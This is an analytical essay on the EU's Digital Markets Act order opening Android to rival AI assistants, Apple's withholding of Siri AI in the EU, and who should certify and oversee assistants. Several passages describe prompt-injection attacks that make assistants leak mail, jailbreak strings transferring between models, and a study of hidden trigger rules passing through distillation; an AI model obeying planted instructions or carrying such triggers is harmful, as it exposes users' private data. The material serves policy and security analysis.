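In most countries, Google and Apple can decide which assistants get deep access to their phones. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires them to give competitors the same access to their operating systems that their own products have. This rule applies to gatekeepers, which are large platform companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services. In July 2026 the Commission issued an order setting out what the rule requires for Android. Google has challenged the order in court, and Apple has responded to the same rule by keeping Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

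### Equal access, with an exception

The rule, Article 6(7), requires interoperability, which means a rival's product can use the same system functions as the platform owner's own product. If Gemini can search the data that apps store on a phone, Google has to let other assistants search it too, free of charge. Google only has to match the access Gemini has. If Android gave Gemini no way to read people's photos, Google wouldn't have to build one for ChatGPT.

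A gatekeeper may restrict access where this is "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of the operating system, the assistant or the features concerned, and it must justify the restriction. The Commission read "integrity" narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iPhones to other companies' headphones and watches. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, the Commission concluded that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate grounds for refusing access. The Commission added that a gatekeeper can't refuse a company access just because it doesn't trust that company.

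That reading makes sense, since a gatekeeper could otherwise use security as an excuse to refuse almost anyone. But an assistant is a harder case than a pair of headphones, because an assistant could read the owner's mail and forward it to a stranger.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives the maximum fine as 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. The law applies before anyone has proved harm to competition. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, defends this, arguing that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, most people might have settled on the assistant that came with their phone.

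The rule covers only the gatekeeper services that the Commission has individually designated. It applies to Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows, but not to macOS. Copilot's access to Windows therefore falls under Article 6(7) in principle, although the Q&A lists only proceedings about Google where AI agents are concerned.

### The 11 Android features

The Commission opened its Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and adopted the decision on 16 July. This was a "specification decision", which tells a company how to comply without ruling on whether it has broken the law. The decision is binding, but the Commission would have to open a separate investigation to fine Google.

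The decision covers 11 features in four groups, all of which the flight request used. Google may require an assistant to pass a certification before it can use five of these features.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Opens on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Responds to its own phrase, even when the display is off | No |
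| Context | Centralized app data | Searches data that apps have stored on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Makes suggestions unprompted, based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carries out tasks that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
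| Actions | Screen automation | Taps through apps in a separate window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Uses Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Runs a local model under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keeps working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

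Google must also open eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Maps, Messages and Phone. A rival assistant could then handle the whole flight request, from finding the booking in Gmail to texting the sister through Messages.

Users decide which assistants to install and can consent to each one using any of the features. Structured integration and centralized app data also depend on the app's developer, who chooses what to share. For screen automation, the European Commission mentions only the user's consent. A rival assistant could therefore operate a bank's app on the user's behalf even if the bank chose to share nothing with it.

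Google can't reserve these features for the default assistant, so someone could keep Gemini as the default and still let a rival search their mail. When Gemini gets a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. The order also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, though it doesn't require those manufacturers to add hardware such as the chip that detects a wake word.

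The "No" for ambient data is the most surprising entry in the last column. A live view of the screen can reveal a private message as easily as a search of stored data can, yet Google may require certification only for the search. This may be partly because ordinary Android apps can already ask for access to the microphone and camera. Rivals must also meet the same conditions on consent and user awareness as Google. But context-aware intelligence, which Google may restrict, uses some of the same inputs, so developers and Google could easily disagree about which feature an app is using.

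### How certification will work

The five restricted features let an assistant search other apps' data, anticipate what the user wants, and act. They also make an assistant dangerous if someone tricks it. Google may limit them to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. The standards must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial conditions.

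A developer will apply for certification to Google or to an independent certifier, which then has four weeks to decide. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google therefore has influence over the certification of its competitors even when they apply to an independent certifier.

The criteria are vague so far. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and have "advanced reasoning capabilities". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have a process for testing how well the assistant resists attack. Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission can't check such conditions the way it could check a list of permissions.

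Google could make the certification criteria measurable. No assistant resists prompt injection reliably, so a certifier that demanded perfect resistance would have to reject every assistant, including Gemini. A fairer test would run the same attacks against Gemini and the applicant and require the applicant to do about as well. Four weeks is probably enough for that. But a pass would cover only the version tested, which the developer could replace the next day.

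Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the restricted features, but only if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer complains that the Commission hasn't defined how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's earlier systems for disabling harmful apps, such as Play Protect, have flagged harmless ones.

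Some power of this kind is necessary, because an assistant that is leaking people's mail shouldn't keep its access during a legal dispute. But the wording seems to fit a dishonest developer better than an honest one with an unpatched flaw. It would have been hard to apply to EchoLeak, since Microsoft wasn't "engaging in" anything when an outsider could extract its customers' data by sending an email.

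The Commission has set these deadlines:

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for consultation |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | Open the features, with Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 at the latest | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, with Android 19 |

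If an assistant's developer applies on 1 May 2027, it should have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the features have to open. That leaves a little time to fix a problem and apply again.

### What changed after the April draft

The European Commission added certification late. Its draft, published on 27 April 2026, would have given equal access to all apps, whether preinstalled or installed by the user, according to the Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*.

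Apple (2026) attacked the draft, although the measures didn't apply to its products. It argued that the Commission relied on user consent alone to protect integrity, and that it was unrealistic to expect people to understand permissions that cover the whole system, stay active and interact with each other. It also complained that Google would be unable to exclude a company it knew was misbehaving.

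Apple was right about consent, although it had an interest in the outcome because the Commission could later apply similar reasoning to iPhones. Many people ignore permission screens, and even those who read them carefully can't tell from them whether an assistant will obey instructions hidden in an email.

The final decision addresses much of this through certification and the power to suspend, but not all of it. Apple had objected that bad actors could use Google's on-device models, which aren't among the five restricted features. But Google already offers Gemini Nano to outside developers, so the decision changes less there than Apple's complaint suggests.

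The scheme is hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Apple in 2025, which was that security and privacy were not separate grounds for limiting access and that the gatekeeper should not choose who benefited. According to Wolters Kluwer, the more likely explanation is that the Commission now considers AI agents riskier than headphones and watches. If so, the Commission was right to change its approach, but it will find it harder to refuse Apple a similar scheme for the iPhone.

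Other changes gave Google more time and made its progress less visible. The final decision moved the draft's early 2027 deadlines to August 2027 and August 2028. The draft had also required public versions of five kinds of progress report. Google now has to provide a public version of the final report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks.

The Commission also dropped some technical detail from the draft. The draft required Google to create or open an API (a documented set of commands that other programs can use) so that rivals could register their wake words. The final text requires only that rivals have "the ability" to register them. Wolters Kluwer prefers the draft because anyone can call an API and check that it works as documented. To enforce the looser wording, the Commission may have to test whether a rival assistant performs as well as Gemini.

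The looser wording has some merit. Google could publish the required API and then give Gemini a faster, undocumented one. Under a rule about results, measuring those results could expose this.

Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features, apparently because it lists access to Google's own apps separately. That is down from 13 in the draft. It treats proactive suggestions as the feature that was removed, but the Commission's description of context-aware intelligence still includes them.

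### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google wrote in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the Commission's rulings "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans." It argued that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the order would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards." Google also said that it had repeatedly offered solutions and that the Commission had discounted extensive evidence of harm to users.

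The European Commission says in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that the measures contain "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. These include consent and certification. The Commission adds that the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act still apply, and that the DMA itself allows Google to protect Android's integrity.

Google and the Commission are partly describing different assistants. Perplexity's assistant on the Galaxy S26 got its access through an agreement with Samsung, which is the kind of vetting Google has in mind. The Commission is more concerned with assistants that people install themselves, which currently can't use most of these features. AI companies without a phone maker deal have had no comparable way to get access.

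Google is right that the order weakens this check, because it bars phone makers from customizing Android in ways that block the required access. But "without these safeguards" is an exaggeration for the five restricted features, because Google will write the certification terms. The objection is stronger for ambient data, where the main safeguard is consent. Neither side can yet show how well certification works, because Google hasn't even published draft terms.

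On 29 September 2026, Google confirmed that it had challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Google argues that the Commission's orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

Google is also challenging a second order from the same day, which requires it to share search data with competing search engines. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) links the warning in its title to this search order. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) likewise reports an objection to sharing search data, the fear that rivals could see people's private searches. Neither is an argument against letting another assistant respond to a wake word.

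Challenging a Commission decision in court doesn't suspend it unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines. Such cases often take years, but the General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper in about eight months. At that speed, a ruling on Android would come in late spring 2027, shortly before the features have to open.

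### Why EU iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and said the same day that it would not release the assistant on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Siri AI will also be unavailable on Apple Watches there, because a watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act. It claimed that it would have to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device, including the ability to read messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's ongoing control.

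A Commission spokesperson replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Euronews, 2026). The spokesperson said that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products, but that Apple may not close the market or choose which AI tools Europeans use.

Both accounts are incomplete, because the DMA helped cause the delay, but Apple also chose to delay. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI only if rivals can get the same access. Apple had not built a way to give them that access, so it could either delay the launch or release the assistant and risk a fine.

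The rule requires equal access, so "nearly unlimited" is also a doubtful description of it. Apple can reduce what it has to share by limiting Siri. For example, if Siri AI has to ask before it buys something, Apple could require rival assistants to ask too.

The better argument for Apple's position is that a rival assistant with the same access to the phone could put users' data at greater risk. Siri AI sends its harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, while a rival might send an email to an ordinary server and keep it for years. Apple also warned that attackers can hijack assistants to steal personal data. This is true, but researchers have shown it with Google's and Microsoft's own assistants as well, so the danger comes from the access, whoever makes the assistant.

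### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between a rival assistant and the phone. Apple sketched the idea in its May response on Android. Assistants would send their requests to a trusted agent within the operating system, which would carry out permitted operations and protect the user against malicious or accidental harm. Users would have equivalent ways to open rival assistants, but those assistants would have no direct access to personal data or other apps.

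Apple hasn't published a detailed design, but the flight request suggests how it might work. The rival assistant would interpret the sentence and ask Apple's agent for the arrival time. The agent would search the owner's mail and return the flight details, but not the email itself. The rival would then write the message, and the agent would check the recipient and send it. This resembles the old principle of separating privileges, because the rival would never have access to the whole mailbox.

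It would also make the rival depend on Apple. If the agent missed the right email, the rival would look incompetent and could do little to improve the search. Nor could the rival look for patterns across someone's messages if the agent didn't support that kind of request. Whether this counted as equal access would depend heavily on whether Siri AI had to use the same agent.

The Trusted System Agent could also become a target. Apple described it as "AI-native", so a model would presumably read the airline's email, or an attacker's imitation of it. Apple told developers in June that only fixed rules can guarantee security against planted instructions. The agent would need such rules too, such as requiring the owner to approve every new recipient.

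The disagreement was mostly about timing. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Had that period started with the release of iOS 27 in September 2026, it would have ended in March 2028. The Commission regarded Apple's plan as an exemption from the law, said it could not grant one, and argued that doing so might let Apple entrench its position in AI.

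Apple and the Commission also disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. Gruber (2026), who writes an influential blog about Apple, quotes a Financial Times report that Apple first proposed the fix in November 2025 but had not yet built it because it wanted assurances from the EU before starting. A Commission official told the newspaper that the Commission had received no concrete proposal or details beyond the general concept, but Apple says its proposal was quite detailed.

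Gruber believes Apple, partly because it spoke on the record and the official was anonymous. That argument is weaker now that the European Commission has published much the same claim under its own name. Gruber's other point is more persuasive. He says the Commission would judge Apple's system only after Apple had built it and competitors had commented, and Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a complex system for the EU only to learn that it didn't comply.

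The refusal looks a little harsh next to the Android decision. Gemini can keep its exclusive access until August 2027, more than a year after the order, while Siri AI gets no such period on the iPhone. But Google is under a binding order with fixed dates, and Gemini was already on the market when the Commission intervened, whereas Apple's request for time was based on software that didn't exist.

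Specification proceedings could narrow the gap, because Apple would learn what it had to build before building it. The Commission has six months to complete them, consults competitors during the process, and issues binding instructions at the end. Apple might object to those instructions. Gruber doubts that Apple would ever accept for iOS what the Commission has demanded of Android, and gives "unrestricted background execution" as an example. But the Commission actually demands that rivals be allowed to run in the background under the same rules as Google's apps, and those rules could still be strict.

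### What the Mac exception shows

In June, Apple promised Siri AI to EU users on macOS 27 and on visionOS 27, the system for its Vision headset. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that those systems fall outside the gatekeeper rules. Apple can therefore give Siri AI deep access on a Mac without giving any other assistant the same access.

This is good evidence that Apple objects to sharing the access, and doesn't consider Siri AI itself too dangerous for Europeans or incompatible with EU privacy law. The GDPR applies on a Mac as much as on an iPhone.

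Apple doesn't have to open Siri's access to rivals on the Mac, so releasing the assistant there doesn't test whether sharing that access would be safe. Nor is the release evidence that Apple invented its security concerns. A company that sincerely feared badly secured rivals would release the assistant where it didn't have to share access and withhold it where it did, and so would a company that wanted to keep rivals out.

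Programs on a Mac can ask the owner for permission to record the screen, read most files and control other apps. Apple evidently accepts that risk on computers, where people expect to install powerful software. It can reasonably hold phones to a stricter standard, since far more people carry one and many of them have never had to decide whether to trust a program with such access. But Apple would have to justify that difference, because it already treats user permission as some protection on the Mac.

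### Talks since June

On 30 June 2026, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones. According to the Financial Times report that Gruber quotes, the two discussed how Apple could launch it without being fined. By then, officials had received hundreds of emails from people who blamed Brussels for depriving them of a new technology.

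The call produced no launch date. In mid-August, Lefebvre wrote that Apple still had no clear timetable, and the question remained unsettled when iOS 27 came out.

Apple and the Commission have since made progress on a separate dispute over how developers distribute apps and do business on Apple's devices. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* describes changes that Apple announced after "close collaboration" with the Commission, and criticizes the Commission for settling the matter this way. The deal suggests the two can still compromise, but app distribution was easier to settle because Apple could change its terms without first inventing a new layer of the operating system.

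## Does control by the platform owner help or hurt oversight?

A platform owner's control makes it easier to police other companies' assistants but harder to police the owner's. Under the European Commission's Android decision, Google will be able to suspend a rival assistant that is causing serious harm, but no outsider has a comparable power to suspend Gemini.

### What control makes possible

Any assistant must go through the operating system to search a mailbox or press a button in another app. The platform owner can screen the assistant before giving it access, log what it does, block an action regardless of the model's output, and withdraw its access on every device at once. Users and regulators can't do most of this themselves. If 50 assistants each used a separate system to access people's mail, an investigator would have to learn 50 systems and ask 50 companies for their logs.

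Regulators also benefit from having one large company to hold responsible. The European Commission needed only one decision to change Android phones from every manufacturer. A small developer might have no European office and little money to pay a fine, and it could close. Google and Apple can't just shut down, and they have a reputation to protect, since people would partly blame the phone if an assistant on it emptied their bank account.

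But these powers help oversight only if the platform owner uses them. Windows has a tool that can record which programs an agent has started, for example, but it is off by default. Certification could also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. If a certified assistant leaked someone's mail, its developer could cite Google's certificate as a defense, while Google could blame the developer.

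### What app stores show

App stores provide more than 15 years of evidence on this argument. Apple reviews every app in its store, and Google does the same for Google Play, though Android owners can also install apps from elsewhere.

Most of the well-known figures come from the platform owners. Apple said it rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions in 2024, which indicates how much reviewing it does, but we can't tell from that number how many harmful apps it approved. In August 2025 Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. It gave the figure while announcing that developers outside its store would have to verify their identity, so it had an interest in justifying that policy. The comparison may also make the store look safer than it is. If Google uses similar scanners to screen apps and to count malware,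 any malware the scanners can't recognize gets into the store without being counted.

Independent figures also favor the store, but by less. In 2020 Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied 12 million Android devices, using data from a company that sells antivirus software. They counted "unwanted" apps, which include adware as well as malware. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installs and 67% of unwanted ones, while other app stores accounted for 5.7% of installs and over 10% of unwanted ones. An install from another store was therefore a little over twice as likely to be unwanted:

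(10 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67 ÷ 87) ≈ 2.3

This is consistent with Google's figure, because Google counted only malware and compared its store with downloads from the internet, which the researchers also found riskier than other app stores. Review evidently works, but most unwanted apps still came from Google's store despite its review process.

Apple's store also had a large failure in 2015, when developers in China used an altered copy of Apple's programming software that added malicious code to their apps. The apps then passed Apple's review, and outside researchers exposed the problem. Apple's control of the store let it remove the apps quickly, and it published a list of the 25 most popular. But the public learned the scale six years later, and only because internal emails emerged in another company's lawsuit against Apple over something else. According to the emails, the malicious code had affected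 about 2,500 apps and 128 million users.

An assistant is harder to review than an app. A reviewer can examine an app's code before release, but an assistant's behavior also depends on a server model that may change after the review and on emails that haven't been written yet. App stores provide good evidence that screening stops some dishonest developers, but much less evidence about how well it works when the developer is honest and the assistant can be fooled.

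### Judging a competitor

ChatGPT competes with Google's own assistant, Gemini, so Google has a clearer reason to treat it unfairly than it has with a flashlight app. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper written before the Commission's final decision, argues that Google is repeating the strategy it used in search. For example, Android ties AppSearch to the assistant role, which only one app can hold at a time, so a rival can't search the phone's app data alongside Gemini. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work properly on it has no other good way to reach them.

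Scott Morton is mainly concerned with competition, but the same facts affect oversight. If each phone has only one assistant with deep access, researchers can't compare it with others under the same conditions. People who distrust it can turn it off, but they may have to buy another phone to get an equally capable one.

Apple often says that opening its system would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton thinks three points refute that argument: users are asking for an assistant that reads their email, Apple has already let Google offer AI services on iPhones, and Apple could set standards for other companies. The first point doesn't address prompt injection, since a user who asks an assistant to read an email hasn't asked it to follow instructions in the email. The second is doubtful because Apple runs its Gemini-based models under its own privacy protections. The third is much stronger,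 and the Commission adopted something similar for Android. But if Google writes and applies the standards, it is again judging its competitors.

Google's own assistant, Gemini, may also avoid the test, because the Commission's certification scheme is for other companies' assistants. Google took about three months to address the notification attack on Gemini. If a certified rival had the same flaw for that long, Google could at least consider suspending it, but nobody outside Google was in a position to decide whether to suspend Gemini.

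Concentrated control also helps governments that want to restrict or spy on people. In September 2021, Apple and Google both removed a tactical voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after the Russian government threatened their staff. Pressuring two companies was enough to remove the app from the official store on almost every phone. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new users in the UK its strongest encryption for online backups, after the government secretly ordered it to provide access to them. A similar order about an assistant could affect everything the assistant can read. But Apple could afford to challenge the British order in court, and a small developer might have complied without telling anyone.

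### Inspectors and alarms

Outsiders need a way to check the platform owner, and the Commission can organize this in two ways. In a "police patrol" system, officials look for violations themselves. In a "fire alarm" system, they give outsiders enough information and a way to complain, then investigate when someone does. Wolters Kluwer borrows these terms from McCubbins and Schwartz, who used them in 1984 to describe how the US Congress supervises government agencies.

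Wolters Kluwer argues that the Android decision shifted oversight from rivals' complaints toward the Commission's own monitoring, because its reduced public reporting and looser technical wording give rivals less to check. The Commission had warned in its 2025 decision on Apple that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power."

Reports from outsiders have a good record of exposing problems with assistants, and they cost the regulator almost nothing. Outside researchers found the calendar attacks on Gemini, EchoLeak and the flaw in Apple's on-device model, and the BBC complained about Apple's false headlines.

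But people raise alarms about problems they notice and care about. Perplexity or OpenAI would probably complain if Gemini could search a phone faster than their assistants could, but they would have less reason to complain about a weakness their own assistants shared. And if an assistant sends someone's mail to a stranger, the victim may not notice. Patrols are better suited to such faults because an inspector with access to a company's logs can look for problems that nobody has reported. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission has the staff for this, which is a practical reason not to rely on patrols, though some would still be useful.

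### One model supplier behind two platforms

Apple and Google compete for phone buyers, but their assistants now depend partly on the same AI models. The companies announced in a joint statement in January that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026).

Apple was more cautious in June, when it described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Four run on Apple's chips, on the device or on servers. Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, said Apple had only "refined" these four using the outputs of Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026). The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, under the protections of Private Cloud Compute.

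Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses neither the models Google deploys to its own customers nor the infrastructure Google uses to deploy them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Siri AI doesn't use Google Search for its facts either.

Together, these statements suggest that Google can't change Siri immediately by updating Gemini. But Siri's best model depends on Google's data centers, and all five models may have inherited some of Gemini's behavior. The companies' statements don't make clear whether Cloud Pro contains any part of Gemini itself.

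Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and some faults transfer more readily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with "teacher" models that had a hidden rule to refuse requests containing a certain trigger. "Student" models trained only on the teachers' text learned little of the rule. Students trained on the teachers' logits, the scores a model uses to choose each next word, could learn much more of it. The students also picked up broader abilities, even from seemingly unrelated lists of numbers.

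Apple hasn't said which kind of output it used. Going by these results, a general tendency in Gemini, such as following politely worded instructions too readily, could reach Siri more easily than a rare hidden fault.

Attacks may also carry over from one model to another. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made a freely available model called Vicuna answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial chatbots. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's models but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suggested that the difference might arise because Vicuna had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, an attacker who finds a weakness in Gemini has a reason to try it on Siri. Nobody has yet shown that such an attack works on both, and Apple's filters and permissions might stop it even if the models respond alike.

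### Would more suppliers help?

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decisions depend on the same system and so tend to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared tool can look best to each user and still make everyone worse off overall.

Choosing another supplier may help less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated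 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers can overstate how independent a set of models is.

The more dramatic result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. The paper compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the outcome is the same for every model, some correlation is inevitable. Two forecasters who always guessed close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

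None of these studies tested assistants with access to a phone, but they suggest that a second AI model is an imperfect check on the first. A fixed rule that stops the assistant from contacting unknown addresses fails for different reasons than a model does, so it may add more protection than a model from a second supplier would.

### Who tests the assistant people actually get?

Published safety tests mostly cover models, while people use assistants that combine a model with their mail, messages and apps. In its June account, Apple reported that human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud model's answers on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7%. Apple also described filters for sensitive content and attacks by human testers in many languages, but gave no safety results. Nor did it discuss there how Siri handles hostile instructions in an email when it can also send messages. Apple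 promised a technical report for later in the summer.

Those tests would be a poor guide to Siri AI's risks even if Apple published every result. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found Siri AI's models weaker than the competition, but thought no other company could match its built-in access to personal data and apps. A weaker model with that access could do more damage than a stronger chatbot that sees only what people type.

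In May 2025, Google DeepMind described how it attacked Gemini in simulated tasks where the model could read emails and call tools. The attacks used planted text designed to make the model leak private information, and Google DeepMind adapted them to each defense, as a real attacker would. This is a much better test than asking the model offensive questions, but a simulation leaves out the filters, permissions and apps on an actual phone.

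Those details matter because a test of the model alone would have missed the gaps EchoLeak relied on, which were in the software around the model.

Outsiders have tested some of these components. Apple opened its on-device model to developers in 2025, which allowed public safety tests such as *A First Look* by CyCraft, a company that sells security services. CyCraft tested the model, not Siri. To test a complete assistant, researchers generally have to attack their own accounts and devices, as Nassi and colleagues did with Gemini, and they can't see the company's logs.

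The EU AI Act leaves a gap in oversight because its strictest testing duties apply to the most powerful general-purpose models and not directly to the assistants built on them, even though an assistant can open someone's mail. Companies that make these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, and reduce any serious risks to society. Makers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to companies that build on them. A company that builds a model into an ordinary assistant mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with AI and label certain AI-generated content.

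This division is clearest when two companies are involved, but it remains when Google makes both Gemini and Android. For Apple, much depends on whether its own models are powerful enough to fall under the AI Act's strictest duties. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Apple gave no figure in its June account.

The Cyber Resilience Act should narrow the gap from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess the security of the whole product, including the online services it needs to work. The Act lists operating systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as "important" products, but a manufacturer that fully follows the EU's agreed standards for these products can do the assessment itself.

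### What the US court changed for Gemini

US courts have dealt with the agreements that put Gemini on phones, but not with Gemini's access to other apps. Judge Mehta's *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) bars Google, in its US deals, from requiring phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Google Play store, and from paying them to keep rival AI products off their phones. Google can still pay for Gemini to be the default, but the deal must end within a year. A deal that makes Gemini the default in Siri can't require Apple to make it the default in its browser too, and must leave Apple free to promote rivals.

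Google objected to including AI products in the rules because Judge Mehta's ruling was that Google had monopolized search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that chatbots now compete with search engines, and that Google might otherwise use its dominance in search to win the chatbot market too. The rules last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

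Samsung can therefore put Perplexity's assistant on a phone without risking its own access to Google Play. This makes it easier for phone makers to offer alternatives, but these distribution rules don't require Google to give rivals Computer Control or the ability to search other apps' data. Gemini could still do more than Perplexity on a phone sold in the US, even if the main button opens Perplexity.

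Even these limits may change. Google has asked an appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states that sued want the court to ban Google from paying for default status in search (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google and the Justice Department asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

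### Three ways to decide who gets access

Someone has to decide which assistants may search a person's mail and act in other apps. It could be the platform owner, an independent body, or the user alone.

| | Owner certifies | Independent body certifies | User consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good technical access, but less reason to expose its own faults | Can run the same tests on every assistant, if companies cooperate | Mostly after something has gone wrong |
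| Independence | Weak, because the owner competes with applicants | Strong only if neither the owner nor the applicants control it | No gatekeeper, but users can't judge the risk |
| Speed | Quick to suspend; may be slow to admit rivals | Slower, especially when assistants change often | Immediate access; slow to remove a bad assistant everywhere |
| Cost | Low for the public; delays can hurt rivals | Fees and expert staff | Low at first, but victims pay for failures |

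User consent is least effective when it is the only safeguard, but it still matters after certification, because a user may not want even a secure assistant.

Google has long used a mixture of the first two arrangements. Since 2019 it has required many outside apps that read Gmail messages to pass a security assessment by a company it approves. It told developers at the time to expect a bill of $15,000 to $75,000 or more. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a two-person company might give up. A public body could charge small developers less, although taxpayers or larger companies would have to make up the difference.

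An outside assessor isn't automatically independent, either. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and pollution fell. A certifier of AI assistants that depends on Google's approval or an applicant's fees has a similar incentive to report favorably.

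The US search case offers another model, in which the court adopted a check that Google wanted but didn't let Google run it. Google must share some search data with qualified competitors, and Mehta had to decide how to keep out companies that would misuse it. The government plaintiffs preferred to audit companies they had become suspicious of. Google wanted every competitor to requalify each year, and Mehta agreed because an audit may come too late to prevent harm. But he left the process to the plaintiffs and a technical committee that assists them.

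A similar split would suit assistants. An independent body could run the same attacks on Gemini and its rivals and publish the results, while Google kept the power to suspend an assistant in an emergency, subject to quick outside review. The body would also need a way to restrict Gemini if Gemini failed the tests, since otherwise failing would have no consequences for the owner's assistant.

Yearly certification would be too slow for assistants, because a company can replace the model on its servers at any time. The certifier could require new tests whenever an assistant got a new model, more data or the ability to take new actions. If each review took the four weeks that the Commission allows for Android and a company changed its model every month, the certifier would barely finish one review before the next began. It would need automated attacks that run in a day, with human testers concentrating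 on the largest changes.
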